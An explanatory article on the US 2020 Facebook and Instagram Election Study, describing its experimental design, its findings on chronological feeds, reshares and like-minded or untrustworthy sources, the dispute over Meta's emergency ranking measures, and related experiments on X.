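# The US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study

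## How the study was organised and what it measured

The US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study examined how the two platforms affected Americans' political attitudes and behaviour around the November 2020 presidential election. Researchers at Meta, which owns both platforms and was called Facebook until 2021, worked on it with 17 outside academics. Its best-known part is a set of experiments in which the team changed consenting users' feeds for three months and asked them about politics before and after the vote. A feed is the scrolling list of posts that users see when they open the app. By default, both platforms show a ranked feed, in which an algorithm orders posts by predicted interest and other signals. The simplest alternative is a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first.

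### Why researchers wanted to work inside the platform

After the 2016 election, many observers accused Facebook of damaging democracy by feeding its users misinformation, although Reissman notes in *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts* that there was no solid evidence that this had changed anyone's vote. Critics also claimed that feeds increased polarization by showing people post after post that they agreed with.

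Outsiders could not check this because they could not see what users saw. Andrew Guess, a Princeton political scientist and one of the 17, told the Princeton School of Public and International Affairs (2023) that the relevant data were "locked up inside the platforms themselves". *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), one of the project's papers, lists what researchers had used instead: web-browsing records, studies of Twitter (which only 23% of the public used), and surveys asking people to recall their own media habits, which people do badly.

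Better exposure data alone would not have shown whether feeds change people's attitudes. In surveys, people with polarized attitudes report consuming more like-minded news, but people with extreme views also seek out such news, so the correlation would appear even if feeds changed nobody's mind. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning what people see, but most are brief and use made-up content. Measuring what a real feed does over weeks requires changing real feeds at random, which only the company can do. But people are likely to doubt a company's findings about itself. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, whose long supplement describes how the whole project worked, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues present the collaboration as an attempt to solve both problems at once.

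### The team and its papers

Social Science One, an initiative that Gary King and Nate Persily founded to broker partnerships between companies and academics, acted as the go-between. It had already arranged for Facebook to release a large dataset on shared web links. Researchers can use a released dataset to describe behaviour, but not to alter a feed, and the new project needed outside scholars and company staff to design studies together.

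Accounts differ slightly on how the partnership began and who chose its two leaders. King and Persily write that they selected Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University, who each chaired a Social Science One committee. Reissman writes that King and Persily recommended the pair to Meta, while according to the project's press release, researchers inside Meta started the partnership. Stroud and Tucker then chose 15 more academics for their expertise and their earlier involvement with Social Science One, and Meta could not veto their choices. The group began meeting in March 2020 and settled on four areas: polarization, political participation, knowledge and misinformation, and beliefs about democratic norms and institutions. Facebook (2020) announced the project at the end of August, as the first invitations to users went out, and expected initial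 papers in mid-2021 at the earliest.

The first four papers appeared on 27 July 2023, two years later than expected, three in *Science* and one in *Nature*. The Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) describes three of them as experiments, which tested chronological feeds, removing reshares (posts passed on from other users) and reducing content from like-minded sources. The fourth measured how much the political news seen by liberals and conservatives differed. Two more papers followed in 2024, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May and *Sociological Science* in December, according to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023, updated in 2025).

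At least four papers from the study were published in 2026. The advertising paper by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) came out in March, and *Nature Human Behaviour* also published Appel, Kim and colleagues' *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (2026). Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues' *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), which reports another feed experiment, followed in July. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2026), again led by Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow, came out in November. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) put the planned total at 16 papers; other accounts give 17.

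### The common design

Meta paid for the research and ran the fieldwork, and NORC at the University of Chicago conducted the surveys. The academic lead authors had the final say on the papers.

Meta drew random samples of adults in the United States who had used Facebook or Instagram in the month before 17 August 2020, after removing employees, advertisers and probable fake accounts. It placed an invitation at the top of each selected user's feed. Users who clicked on it saw a consent form stating that over the next four months they might see more or fewer posts on certain topics, or more from some friends and less from others, and that the researchers would link their survey answers to their activity data for 2020. Participants were offered at least $30 for completing all the surveys, though each of the two post-election surveys alone ended up paying at least $20. According to the enrolment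 questionnaire, 309,243 users consented across both platforms.

Far fewer people entered any one experiment, because only those who also completed the second survey were eligible. A computer then randomly assigned them to a control group, whose feeds stayed the same, or to one of several changed versions of the platform. It randomised within blocks of users who were similar in party, race or ethnicity, number of friends and whether they lived in a swing state, so that the groups would match closely on those traits. Random assignment also put similar proportions of committed partisans and people who ignore politics in each group. If the groups' attitudes later differ by more than chance would produce, the natural explanation is the change to the feed rather than self-selection.

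For the feed experiments the changes ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, around five survey waves:

| Wave | Dates in 2020 | Place in the design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 August – 12 September | Enrolment and a short survey |
| 2 | 8 – 23 September | Baseline attitudes, before any change |
| 3 | 9 – 23 October | During the change, before the election |
| 4 | 4 – 18 November | During the change, from the day after the election |
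| 5 | 9 – 23 December | The last two weeks of the change |

The attitude results come from waves 4 and 5, which took place while the feeds were still altered. Other parts of the project used a sixth wave, conducted in February and March 2021. Meta also logged what each participant saw, clicked on and shared, so the researchers could confirm that a change had affected participants' feeds before testing whether it had affected their opinions.

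The team also preregistered the studies, meaning that it filed its hypotheses and planned analyses before the data were available. It did this on 23 September 2020, the day before the feeds changed, and kept the plans under embargo until publication. Preregistration mattered because the researchers planned so many comparisons. Nyhan and colleagues planned 272 estimates for subgroups of users on their main outcomes alone. At the usual 5% threshold, about 14 of those would look like real effects even if the feed changes affected no one, and a researcher free to choose afterwards could build a paper on them. The team also adjusted its significance tests for the number of comparisons. It updated the plans in May 2023, and the papers list the departures from them.

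For ethical reasons, the experiments withheld things that critics suspected of doing harm, such as ranking algorithms or untrustworthy sources, and did not increase anyone's exposure to them. Nyhan and colleagues point out that this choice has a drawback, since removing like-minded content might reduce polarization by less than adding the same amount would increase it. The team also set a stopping rule like those used in clinical trials. They would have ended any treatment that cut voter registration or the intention to vote by significantly more than five percentage points, or that raised the share of untrustworthy or false content in the feed by significantly more than ten. They checked on 26 October, found every effect well below those limits, and let the experiments run.

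### Who took part, and how weights correct for it

The participants were not representative of Facebook users. In the like-minded-sources experiment, which had 23,377 participants, 57.3% were women, 50.7% had a college degree and 54.1% were Democrats or leaned that way. Participants also used the platforms more than most users did. In the experiment on chronological feeds, those who kept the ranked feed spent 73% more time on the platforms per day than the average monthly user in the United States. The Instagram samples leaned further towards the Democrats. In the control groups of the advertising experiment, 69.5% of Instagram participants were Democrats, compared with 52.5% on Facebook, and their average age was 31, compared with 42. The team noticed the political imbalance early, and from the second week of recruitment it invited more moderates and conservatives.

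The researchers used survey weights to address the imbalance that remained. If graduates make up half of a sample but only a third of all users, the sample has the right mix when each graduate's answers count for two thirds of a person and each non-graduate's for one and a third. The actual procedure, which Allcott and colleagues describe in the advertising supplement, balanced many traits at once. The researchers first gave more weight to kinds of users who were under-represented in the sample, judged for Facebook by predicted ideology, number of friends, political Pages followed and days of use. They then adjusted the weights until the shares by race, party and education matched those of Facebook or Instagram users in AmeriSpeak, a separate survey panel. Finally, they capped the largest 1% of weights so that a few unusual people could not dominate an estimate.

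Weighting can correct only for measured traits. If people who agree to join an election study react to their feeds differently from otherwise similar people who ignore the invitation, weighting will not reveal it. In the like-minded-sources experiment, the weighted and unweighted estimates for attitudes were very similar, which is mildly reassuring about the measured traits but not about unmeasured ones.

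### Two kinds of polarization

The word "polarization" covers at least two things in these papers, and a feed could in principle affect one without the other.

Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other. The advertising paper measures it using three ratings of each party. Participants rated the party's ordinary supporters and its candidates on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100, and judged how smart its supporters are on a five-point scale. For each rating, the researchers subtracted the other party's score from the score for the participant's own party. They then put the three gaps on a common scale and averaged them, leaving out people who lean towards neither party.

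Issue polarization is how far people's policy positions line up with their party or ideological side. The questions covered disputes of 2020: refugees, Obamacare, mask mandates, an extra $600 a week in unemployment benefit, police budgets, a ban on Chinese-owned apps, and whether Black people and women are treated fairly. The researchers gave each answer a higher score the closer it was to the average of the person's own party. A Republican who supports repealing Obamacare, opposes mask mandates and is fond of his Democratic neighbours would score high on issue polarization and low on affective polarization. The measures vary between papers. Nyhan and colleagues, for instance, score issue positions by how consistently liberal or conservative they are, and measure ideological extremity separately.

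### How to read an estimate near zero

Thermometer gaps and policy scores are measured on different scales, so the papers report most effects in standard deviations (s.d.), a measure of how much people differ on an outcome. For example, if the standard deviation of the thermometer gap were 30 points, an effect of 0.1 s.d. would be 3 points.

Suppose an experiment changes people's feeds and finds that the gap is 0.02 s.d., or 0.6 of a point, smaller in the treated group than in the control group. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from −0.12 to +0.08 s.d. The interval includes zero, so this is a null result, meaning the estimate cannot be distinguished from zero. But the interval also includes a true reduction of 0.08 s.d., or 2.4 points, which is about a twentieth of the whole gap. Calling the result "no effect" would wrongly rule out a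 reduction of that size.

Equivalence bounds, the effect sizes beyond which the data rule out an effect, are more useful in such a case. The calculation tests each direction separately at the 5% level, and in the example it puts the bound at about 0.10 s.d. either way. The experiment therefore rules out a change of more than about 3 points in the gap, but it cannot distinguish zero from most smaller changes. Whether 3 points is small is a judgement about politics.

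How tight the bound can be depends on the sample size. Nyhan and colleagues calculated beforehand that about 24,500 participants would let them detect a shift of 1.6 percentage points in vote choice among likely voters. Precision improves with the square root of the sample size, so detecting a shift half as large would have taken roughly four times as many people.

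## Replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one

Some critics of ranked feeds want platforms to return to chronological ones, hoping this would make users less polarized. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested the idea on Facebook and Instagram in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*. They predicted that the chronological feed would reduce both issue and affective polarization. But according to Iyer, they also expected participants to know less about the campaign and participate less in politics.

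### How use and content changed

People used the platforms less without the ranking. The control group spent 73% more time per day than the average monthly user, but the chronological group spent only 37% more, according to the Center for Social Media and Politics. Dividing 1.37 by 1.73 gives 0.79, so the chronological feed cut time by about 21%. Iyer writes instead that the chronological group spent 73% less time than the control group, which seems to be a misreading of the control group's lead over the average user. (Iyer's entry on the reshare experiment, which ran only on Facebook, gives the same 73% for its control group, so the figures are probably for Facebook.)

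Treated users also liked, commented and reshared less. They spent some of the time they saved on other apps. Iyer reports that over the whole study they spent 36% more time on TikTok (2.19 hours) and 20% more on YouTube (5.63 hours). Both apps also use recommendation algorithms, so the experiment partly replaced one ranked feed with another.

The content of the feeds changed in several ways. The table uses figures from the Center for Social Media and Politics. Its last column is calculated by assuming that the average share equals the share in the ranked feed.

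| Content | Platform | Average share of feeds | Change in the chronological feed | Implied new share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | Facebook | 13.5% | +15.2% | 15.6% |
| Political | Instagram | 5.3% | +4.8% | 5.6% |
| From untrustworthy sources | Facebook | 2.6% | +68.8% | 4.4% |
| From untrustworthy sources | Instagram | 1.3% | +22.1% | 1.6% |
| Uncivil | Facebook | 3.2% | −43% | 1.8% |
| Uncivil | Instagram | 1.6% | no decrease | – |

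About 44 of every 1,000 posts in the chronological Facebook feed came from untrustworthy sources, compared with 26 in the ranked feed, while about 18 were uncivil, compared with 32. A likely reason for the increase in posts from untrustworthy sources is that a chronological feed gives the most space to whoever posts most often and drops any penalty that the ranking applied to particular sources. The number of these posts that people saw probably rose by less than their share did, because people with the chronological feed spent less time on Facebook. If they scrolled past a fifth fewer posts, in line with that drop in time, they saw about a third more posts from untrustworthy sources than the control group.

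The percentage gap also depends on which feed is the baseline. The chronological feed had 68.8% more untrustworthy content than the ranked feed, which means the ranked feed had about 41% less than the chronological one (1 ÷ 1.688 ≈ 0.59). The 41% figure is the one used in the dispute over the experiment.

On Facebook, the chronological feed reduced the share of content from like-minded sources from 53.7% to 48.1%, and the share from cross-cutting sources, those on the other political side, from 20.7% to 18.7%. Content from moderate friends and sources with ideologically mixed audiences made up a larger share. There are no matching figures for Instagram, where Meta does not classify posts by ideology, according to Savchuk (2023), in *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization*.

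### Effects on attitudes

Guess and colleagues found that the chronological feed had no significant effect on issue polarization, affective polarization, political knowledge or turnout during the three months. Facebook users with a chronological feed were less likely to like a political post or mention a candidate on the platform. Savchuk reports that, off the platform, they signed petitions and attended rallies at about the same rate as other users.

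The experiment could have missed a small effect on affective polarization. Tom Cunningham, an economist who used to work at Facebook and Twitter, estimates in *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* that the effect was less than about 0.03 s.d. in this experiment and the project's two other feed experiments published in 2023. That would be less than one point on the thermometer scale in the earlier example. He estimates that affective polarization in the United States has grown by 1.1 s.d. over the past 40 years.

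The paper concludes that "our findings rule out even modest effects", in a passage quoted by the magazine Reason (2023). That seems right for the effect on an individual whose own feed changes for three months while everyone else's stays the same. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if a platform dropped ranking for everyone, because the treated users' friends still had ranked feeds, which shaped what those friends saw and passed on. Ranking may also change what people write, by rewarding posts that get reactions. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that Guess and colleagues could not capture this. The same paper asked Twitter users about individual tweets and found that those picked by the engagement-based ranking left them with a worse view of their political opponents than tweets from a chronological timeline did.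 Reactions to single posts may fade, and the paper leaves open whether they add up to lasting attitudes.

A simulation gives some reason to take the point about whole platforms seriously. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated moving every user to a chronological feed and found that the debate as a whole became less segregated. This result depends on the model's assumptions about how people behave, though, and segregation of a debate is a different outcome from how individuals feel about the other party.

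### The dispute over the emergency measures

The control group saw Facebook's usual ranked feed, but Facebook changed the ranking partway through the experiment. Around the start of November 2020, Meta began introducing 63 temporary changes to the ranking, its "break-glass" measures, to limit the spread of false claims of voter fraud and other untrustworthy news. The paper by Guess and colleagues did not report these changes.

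The measures probably affected the two groups differently, because they pushed untrustworthy sources down in the ranked feed but could not do so in a feed sorted by time. This would have widened the gap between the groups, and readers could conclude that Facebook's ordinary ranking protected people from misinformation better than it did.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues tried to estimate the size of the problem in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, a letter published in *Science* in September 2024. They used a separate dataset from Meta that records how often people viewed web links on Facebook. They sorted more than a thousand news outlets into trustworthy and untrustworthy using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that scores outlets for factual reporting, and followed each group's weekly views for about a year. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021,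 untrustworthy outlets' share of news views was around 24% lower than in the months before and after. Ratings from a second service, NewsGuard, gave similar results. Bagchi and colleagues concluded that the temporary measures might account for a considerable part of the 41% gap.

This is suggestive evidence, but it is a before-and-after comparison with no control group. News habits change after an election whatever a platform does. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that election misinformation may also have surged around the same time. A surge before the vote would make the later drop look too large, while a surge after the vote would hide part of the drop. University College Dublin's press release, *New eLetter in Science questions Meta-funded study* (2024), stated the result less carefully than their letter, changing "around" 24% to "at least" 24%.

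Guess and colleagues replied in *Science* that their results were always "in comparison to the feed-ranking algorithm used by Facebook at the time". They agreed that readers should not apply the results to the algorithms of other periods, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. They also pointed to a passage in the original paper about how changes to the algorithm might affect its interpretation, and stood by their conclusions.

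The disagreement is partly about the word "validity". Bagchi and colleagues write that a changing control condition affects the validity of the study. But people were assigned to the two groups at random, and both groups went through the same weeks, so the difference between them is still a sound estimate of the chronological feed's effect in late 2020. The result does apply less well to other periods. That is a serious loss, because few people read the paper only to learn about that unusual autumn, and its abstract contrasts chronological feeds with "the default algorithms" without mentioning the measures.

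*Science* published alongside the letter an editorial, Thorp and Vinson's *Context matters in social media* (2024). Holden Thorp, the editor-in-chief of *Science*, told the Wall Street Journal that the paper did not warrant a correction, but that *Science* had to make sure people who read the paper would learn of the concerns, especially with another presidential election weeks away. Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing* excerpts the Wall Street Journal's report.

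It is less clear who knew about the measures at the time. Meta said it had been transparent with the researchers. According to Courthouse News, Michael Wagner, the project's outside rapporteur, told Thorp that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely. These accounts are compatible, because Meta could have disclosed the changes without anyone working out how they affected the control group.

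Bagchi and colleagues also suggest that a company could adjust its algorithm to look better when it knows it is being studied. They give no evidence that Meta did this, and fear of unrest after the election explains the measures well enough.

### How much of the gap the measures could explain

In the table, untrustworthy content made up 2.6% of the ranked Facebook feed and 4.4% of the chronological one, a gap of 1.8 percentage points. A rough estimate of how much the emergency measures contributed to this gap assumes that they caused the whole 24% drop that Bagchi and colleagues found, that they did not affect the chronological feed, and that the same drop applied to the experiment's measure of untrustworthy content.

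If the measures were in force throughout the experiment, the ranked feed would have contained about 3.4% untrustworthy content without them (2.6% ÷ 0.76). The gap between the two feeds would then have been about 1.0 point, so the measures would explain a little under half of the observed gap. The ranked feed would have had 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, instead of 41% less.

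But the experiment began on 24 September and the drop began on 3 November, so only 51 of the experiment's 91 days fall in the later period. A 24% drop over those 51 days averages about 13% over the whole experiment, which puts untrustworthy content at 3.0% of the ordinary ranked feed. By this estimate, the measures explain a bit less than a quarter of the gap, and the ordinary ranked feed still has 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one.

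The second figure is the better guess, though neither is precise, because the two teams counted different things. Bagchi and colleagues counted only links that had been shared at least 100 times and led to news outlets with mixed or worse ratings for accuracy. Guess and colleagues counted every post from sources with two or more reports against them, whether or not it contained news. A measure that demoted dubious news links could have had a much smaller effect on the second category, or a larger one if it demoted the sources' posts in general. Still, under these assumptions, the ranked feed shows less untrustworthy content than the chronological one even after a generous allowance for the measures.

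The calculation doesn't cover the results on attitudes, which are harder to correct. If the measures made the ranked feed less inflammatory, the control group may have been less polarized than in an ordinary autumn, and the chronological feed had less room to reduce polarization. Cunningham makes the related point that Facebook had already sharply reduced the partisan content in circulation before the experiments. Nobody has measured how much these changes affected the null result.

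### An independent experiment on X

An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, raises a different problem with the null result. In 2023, X users could choose between a ranked feed (the "For you" tab) and a chronological one (the "Following" tab), so researchers could pay people to use one or the other without the company's help. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recruited American users through the polling company YouGov and paid them to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks that summer. 4,965 people completed the final survey.

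About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed before the study, and the rest the ranked feed, which gave the researchers two experiments. They could compare people who switched to the ranked feed with people who didn't among the 1,206 who started with the chronological feed, and people who switched to the chronological feed with people who didn't among the 3,759 who started with the ranked feed.

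| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Use of X and engagement | +0.14 s.d. | −0.06 s.d. (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 s.d. | no significant effect |
| Belief that the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable | +0.08 s.d. | no significant effect |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 s.d. | no significant effect |
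| Partisanship and affective polarization | no significant effect | no significant effect |

Switching the algorithm on made people 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and 5.5 points more likely to call the Trump investigations unacceptable. An index of all the policy and news questions moved to the right by 0.12 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21. Republicans and independents seem to have driven the shift, though the sample was too small to test this reliably. Switching the algorithm off had no effect, and a small sample doesn't explain this, since that group was three times as large.

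Gauthier and colleagues think that the accounts people follow explain much of the difference. X's algorithm showed more conservative posts and more posts from political activists than the chronological feed did, and fewer than half as many posts from news organisations. People who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists, and those who switched it off kept following the accounts they had already found.

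This limits what any switch-off test can show. Suppose a ranked feed introduced a user to an activist some years ago, and she began to follow him. If an experiment now moves her to a chronological feed, she still gets his posts, but in a different order. A similar user in the control group also follows him. Any effect he has already had on both users' opinions cancels out when they are compared. The experiment by Guess and colleagues was a switch-off test, because the ranked feed was the default on both platforms and most participants had presumably used it for years. Its null result is equally consistent with ranking never having affected anyone's politics and with ranking having had a lasting effect before September 2020.

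The X experiment does not establish, even for X, that the algorithm's effects last after it is switched off. The people who started with the chronological feed had chosen it. They were slightly older and better educated, and used X more for news. The asymmetry between switching the algorithm on and switching it off remained when the researchers reweighted the two groups to resemble each other on these traits, but people who pick their own settings may also differ in ways the researchers did not measure. Nobody in the study switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the researchers had to infer that its effects last by comparing different people.

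The result also may not apply to Facebook. About half of the posts in participants' X feeds were political, compared with 13.5% of the content on Facebook in 2020. Elon Musk had owned X for more than six months when the experiment began, and its algorithm favoured conservative posts. An algorithm that amplified both sides might not move opinion in either direction. Neither study found that changing the feed had an effect on affective polarization, the outcome that critics of Facebook worry about most.

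The findings are less comparable on issues, because Guess and colleagues measured issue polarization rather than a general move to the right. A move to the right brings Republicans closer to their party's positions and takes Democrats further from theirs, so the two changes can partly cancel out in an average of how closely people follow their party. A Facebook feed that shifted everyone's views in one direction could therefore have barely changed the polarization score.

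## Feeds without reshares and with fewer like-minded or untrustworthy sources

The chronological feed changed several things at once. Other experiments in the project kept the ranked feed and reduced one suspected cause of polarization, either reshares, like-minded sources or untrustworthy sources.

### Removing reshares

Posts go viral largely through reshares, so critics suspect that reshares spread false and inflammatory material. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues tested this in *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), a study of about 23,000 Facebook users. They removed all reshares from the feeds of a randomly chosen group for three months. They expected this to reduce polarization but also, according to Iyer, to leave people knowing less about the campaign.

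By Iyer's figures, the group without reshares spent only about 5% less time on Facebook than the control group, compared with about 21% less for the group with the chronological feed. Participants also didn't shift significantly to other apps, so this experiment was a cleaner test of the effect of the feed's content than the chronological feed experiment.

Feeds without reshares had less political news. Content from untrustworthy sources also fell, by nearly a third according to the think tank R Street's *How Much Do Re-shares on Social Media Change Beliefs or Opinions?* The share of content from friends fell by 10 percentage points, and posts from groups and Pages replaced it. The political balance of sources hardly changed. Like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 51.1% of the feed and cross-cutting ones from 20.7% to 19.7%. Participants clicked and reacted less overall, and clicked on fewer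 links to partisan news.

Participants whose feeds had no reshares also knew less about the news. The drop was clear in the unweighted sample, but when Guess and colleagues weighted the sample to resemble all users, they could no longer distinguish it from zero. Weighting usually makes estimates noisier, so this doesn't show that other users would have been unaffected. A loss of knowledge is plausible because reshares spread reliable news as well as falsehoods.

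There was no detectable change in polarization, belief in various factual claims, trust in the media, belief that the election was legitimate, or support for political violence.

### If everyone lost reshares

Like the chronological-feed experiment, this one changed the feeds of only a few people. Its participants made up about one in 10,000 of Facebook's 231 million monthly adult users in the United States. That was far too few for anyone who posts to notice, so a Page that wrote angry posts to get reshares had as much reason to write them as before.

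If Facebook removed reshares for everyone, publishers would lose a major route to new readers and would probably change what they publish. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that this kind of adaptation is an effect of ranking separate from persuasion. People who post learn which messages ranking promotes, and over time the supply of posts changes for every user, including those who never see a ranked feed. Ranking could therefore seriously damage the supply of information even if its short-term effects on individuals' beliefs are small.

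Clementson's article is a commentary, and evidence about how much posters actually adapt is needed to support its argument. *Ranking for engagement*, by Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, offers some theoretical support. It models a feedback loop between what users do and what the algorithm makes visible, and in the model, giving more weight to likes and reshares amplifies misinformation. A model can show that the mechanism is coherent, but not how large its effect is on Facebook.

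Removing reshares for everyone might not do more good than removing them for a few people. Publishers of outrage might lose their audience, but so might newspapers, and people who now get news from friends might not get it at all. An experiment on individuals cannot settle this, however many it recruits. Researchers would have to remove reshares for whole communities, or a whole country, and compare them with similar places left unchanged.

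### Demoting like-minded sources

Many critics blame polarization on "echo chambers", in which people hear mostly from their own side. Nyhan and colleagues first measured how common echo chambers are on Facebook. The median user got 50.4% of their content from like-minded sources and 14.7% from cross-cutting ones. Only 20.6% of users got more than three quarters of their content from like-minded sources, but that is almost 48 million people.

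These figures depend on an internal Facebook classifier, which gave every user a score from 0 (left-leaning) to 1 (right-leaning). A Page's or group's score was the average for its audience. The researchers treated sources at 0.4 or below as liberal, sources at 0.6 or above as conservative, and the rest as neither. They sorted participants into only two groups, conservative if they scored above 0.5 and liberal otherwise. The classifier did not score individual posts, so a conservative user's holiday photos counted as like-minded content for a conservative friend.

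For the treatment group among the 23,377 participants, Facebook moved all posts from like-minded sources down the feed, including non-political ones. The researchers included these because political posts made up only 6.9% of what the median user saw, so demoting those alone would hardly have changed some people's feeds. Non-political posts can also remind people which group they belong to. Using a pre-test, the researchers made the demotion as strong as they could without leaving some feeds nearly empty.

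The table shows the average participant's feed on a typical day. The view counts for cross-cutting and other sources are calculated from their shares.

| Source | Control group | Treatment group |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% (143 views) | 36.2% (92 views) |
| Cross-cutting | 20.7% (about 55) | 27.9% (about 71) |
| Neither | 25.6% (about 68) | 35.9% (about 92) |
| All sources | 267 views | 255 views |

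Participants saw about 51 fewer posts a day from like-minded sources and about 16 more from sources with opposing politics. Most of the replacement posts came from sources in neither group, because people follow few sources they disagree with and the feed draws mainly on what they follow.

Treated participants engaged less with like-minded sources in total, but they were more likely to engage with each like-minded post they saw. Their rate of commenting on and resharing these posts rose by 0.13 s.d. They were also slightly less likely to engage with each cross-cutting post. Nyhan and colleagues take this as a sign that an algorithm cannot fully counteract people's tendency to seek out congenial content. But the demotion could also have changed the engagement rates without changing anyone's preference for such content, because it filtered the posts. A like-minded post had to overcome a penalty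 to appear near the top, so those that did were probably the ones predicted to appeal most to the user. The extra cross-cutting posts were ones that would normally have ranked lower.

The researchers had chosen eight main attitude measures in advance:

- affective polarization
- ideological extremity
- how consistently liberal or conservative people were in their issue positions, in their views of social groups, and in their vote choice and views of the candidates (three measures)
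- how closely people followed their party's line in beliefs about election misconduct and results, in views of the electoral system, and in respect for election norms (three measures)

Reducing content from like-minded sources did not significantly change any of the eight outcomes. Seven of the estimates were within 0.03 s.d. of zero. The eighth, for vote choice and views of the candidates, was 0.056 s.d. in the direction of more ideological consistency, the opposite of what critics of echo chambers would expect. For all eight, the equivalence bounds rule out effects of 0.12 s.d. or more. None of the 272 subgroup estimates was significant after adjustment either. Participants did not report compensating by using more like-minded media elsewhere, which removes one possible explanation for the result.

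Nyhan and colleagues suggest that political content is a small part of Facebook, that Facebook is a small part of what people read and hear, and that opinions are hard to move during a presidential campaign. They acknowledge that the experiment could not measure the effects of years of earlier use. They found no sign that the experiment's effect differed by how long people had been on Facebook. This is weak evidence against a large cumulative effect of earlier use, since newer users should have accumulated less of it.

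The correction that *Nature* published in November 2023 (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023, *Author Correction*) does not affect any of this. It only removes one row from a supplementary table. The row listed a count of violations of Facebook's policy on "coordinated inauthentic behavior", but that policy does not apply to individual pieces of content.

### Demoting hostile posts instead

A post's content may matter more than its source. Showing people fewer posts from like-minded sources reduced uncivil content only from 3.15% to 2.81% of views, or by a little over one post a day. If hostility towards the other party is what polarizes people, the experiment left most of it in their feeds.

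In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues directly varied how much hostile political content people saw on X, without the company's help. *Science* published the final version in November 2025. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their ranked feed and sent it to a large language model, which checked each political post for eight features, such as animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four counted as hostile. One experiment, with 727 people, moved these posts down the feed. A second, with 529 people, added more of them. Each had its own control group, and the changes lasted a week in the summer of 2024.

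Demoting hostile posts cut participants' exposure to them by 91%. The day after the experiment, these participants rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer than the control group did on the 100-point thermometer (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Participants who saw more hostile posts rated the other party 2.48 degrees cooler (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to at least three years of change in American partisan feeling. The experiment did not remove posts from anyone's feed. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that they wanted to avoid concerns about censorship.

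The Facebook experiment would probably have detected an effect of this size. Nyhan and colleagues report that their sample was large enough to detect a change in affective polarization of 0.019 standard deviations, which is less than its average annual growth since 1978. Sample size is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between the two results, and the difference fits the idea that hostile content matters more than like-minded sources.

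The difference between the X and Facebook results could have other explanations. About a third of what the X participants saw was political, partly because the researchers excluded people whose feeds contained hardly any politics. Piccardi and colleagues asked about feelings the day after a single week of changes, while the Facebook surveys came six to thirteen weeks into the experiment, after the election. The effect on X could have faded after that long. Both confidence intervals on X also come close to zero, so the true effects could be much smaller than two degrees.

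In the X experiment, adding hostile posts raised exposure to them by only 23% but changed feelings about as much as a 91% cut did. This suggests that adding polarizing content might do more harm than removing it does good, though the estimates are too imprecise to establish that. If the asymmetry is real, the Meta project was more likely to find no effect because it decided, for ethical reasons, never to increase exposure to suspect content.

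### Removing untrustworthy sources

Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues tested the effects of showing people less content from sources that repeatedly post falsehoods. A Facebook Page, group or website, or an Instagram account, counted as untrustworthy once Meta had given it at least two strikes based on its fact-checking partners' ratings.

Such content made up 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw and 0.1% of what the median Instagram user saw, according to AdNews' *STUDY* (2026). But 23% of Facebook users, or 53 million accounts, received about 80% of it on Facebook. For the most exposed 2.5%, it made up at least 14% of what they saw there. Most of it came from sources that people had chosen to follow, rather than from recommendations or reshares. This limits how much of the exposure the algorithm can explain, although an algorithm may have helped people find those sources.

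The experiment covered nearly 16,000 people on the two platforms and removed posts by untrustworthy sources from the feeds of half of them for three months. Exposure to these posts through the feed fell by about 70%. The average daily views reported in AdNews fell by less, about 54% on each platform, from 5.6 to 2.6 for Facebook users and from 22.9 to 10.6 for Instagram users. This drop was probably smaller because people also see posts outside the feed, for instance by visiting a Page directly.

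None of the ten outcomes on each platform changed measurably. They included belief in false claims, the ability to tell true claims from false ones, polarization and trust in the media. The result was the same among people who had seen the most untrustworthy content beforehand. An effect would matter most in this group, but the estimates for these people are less precise.

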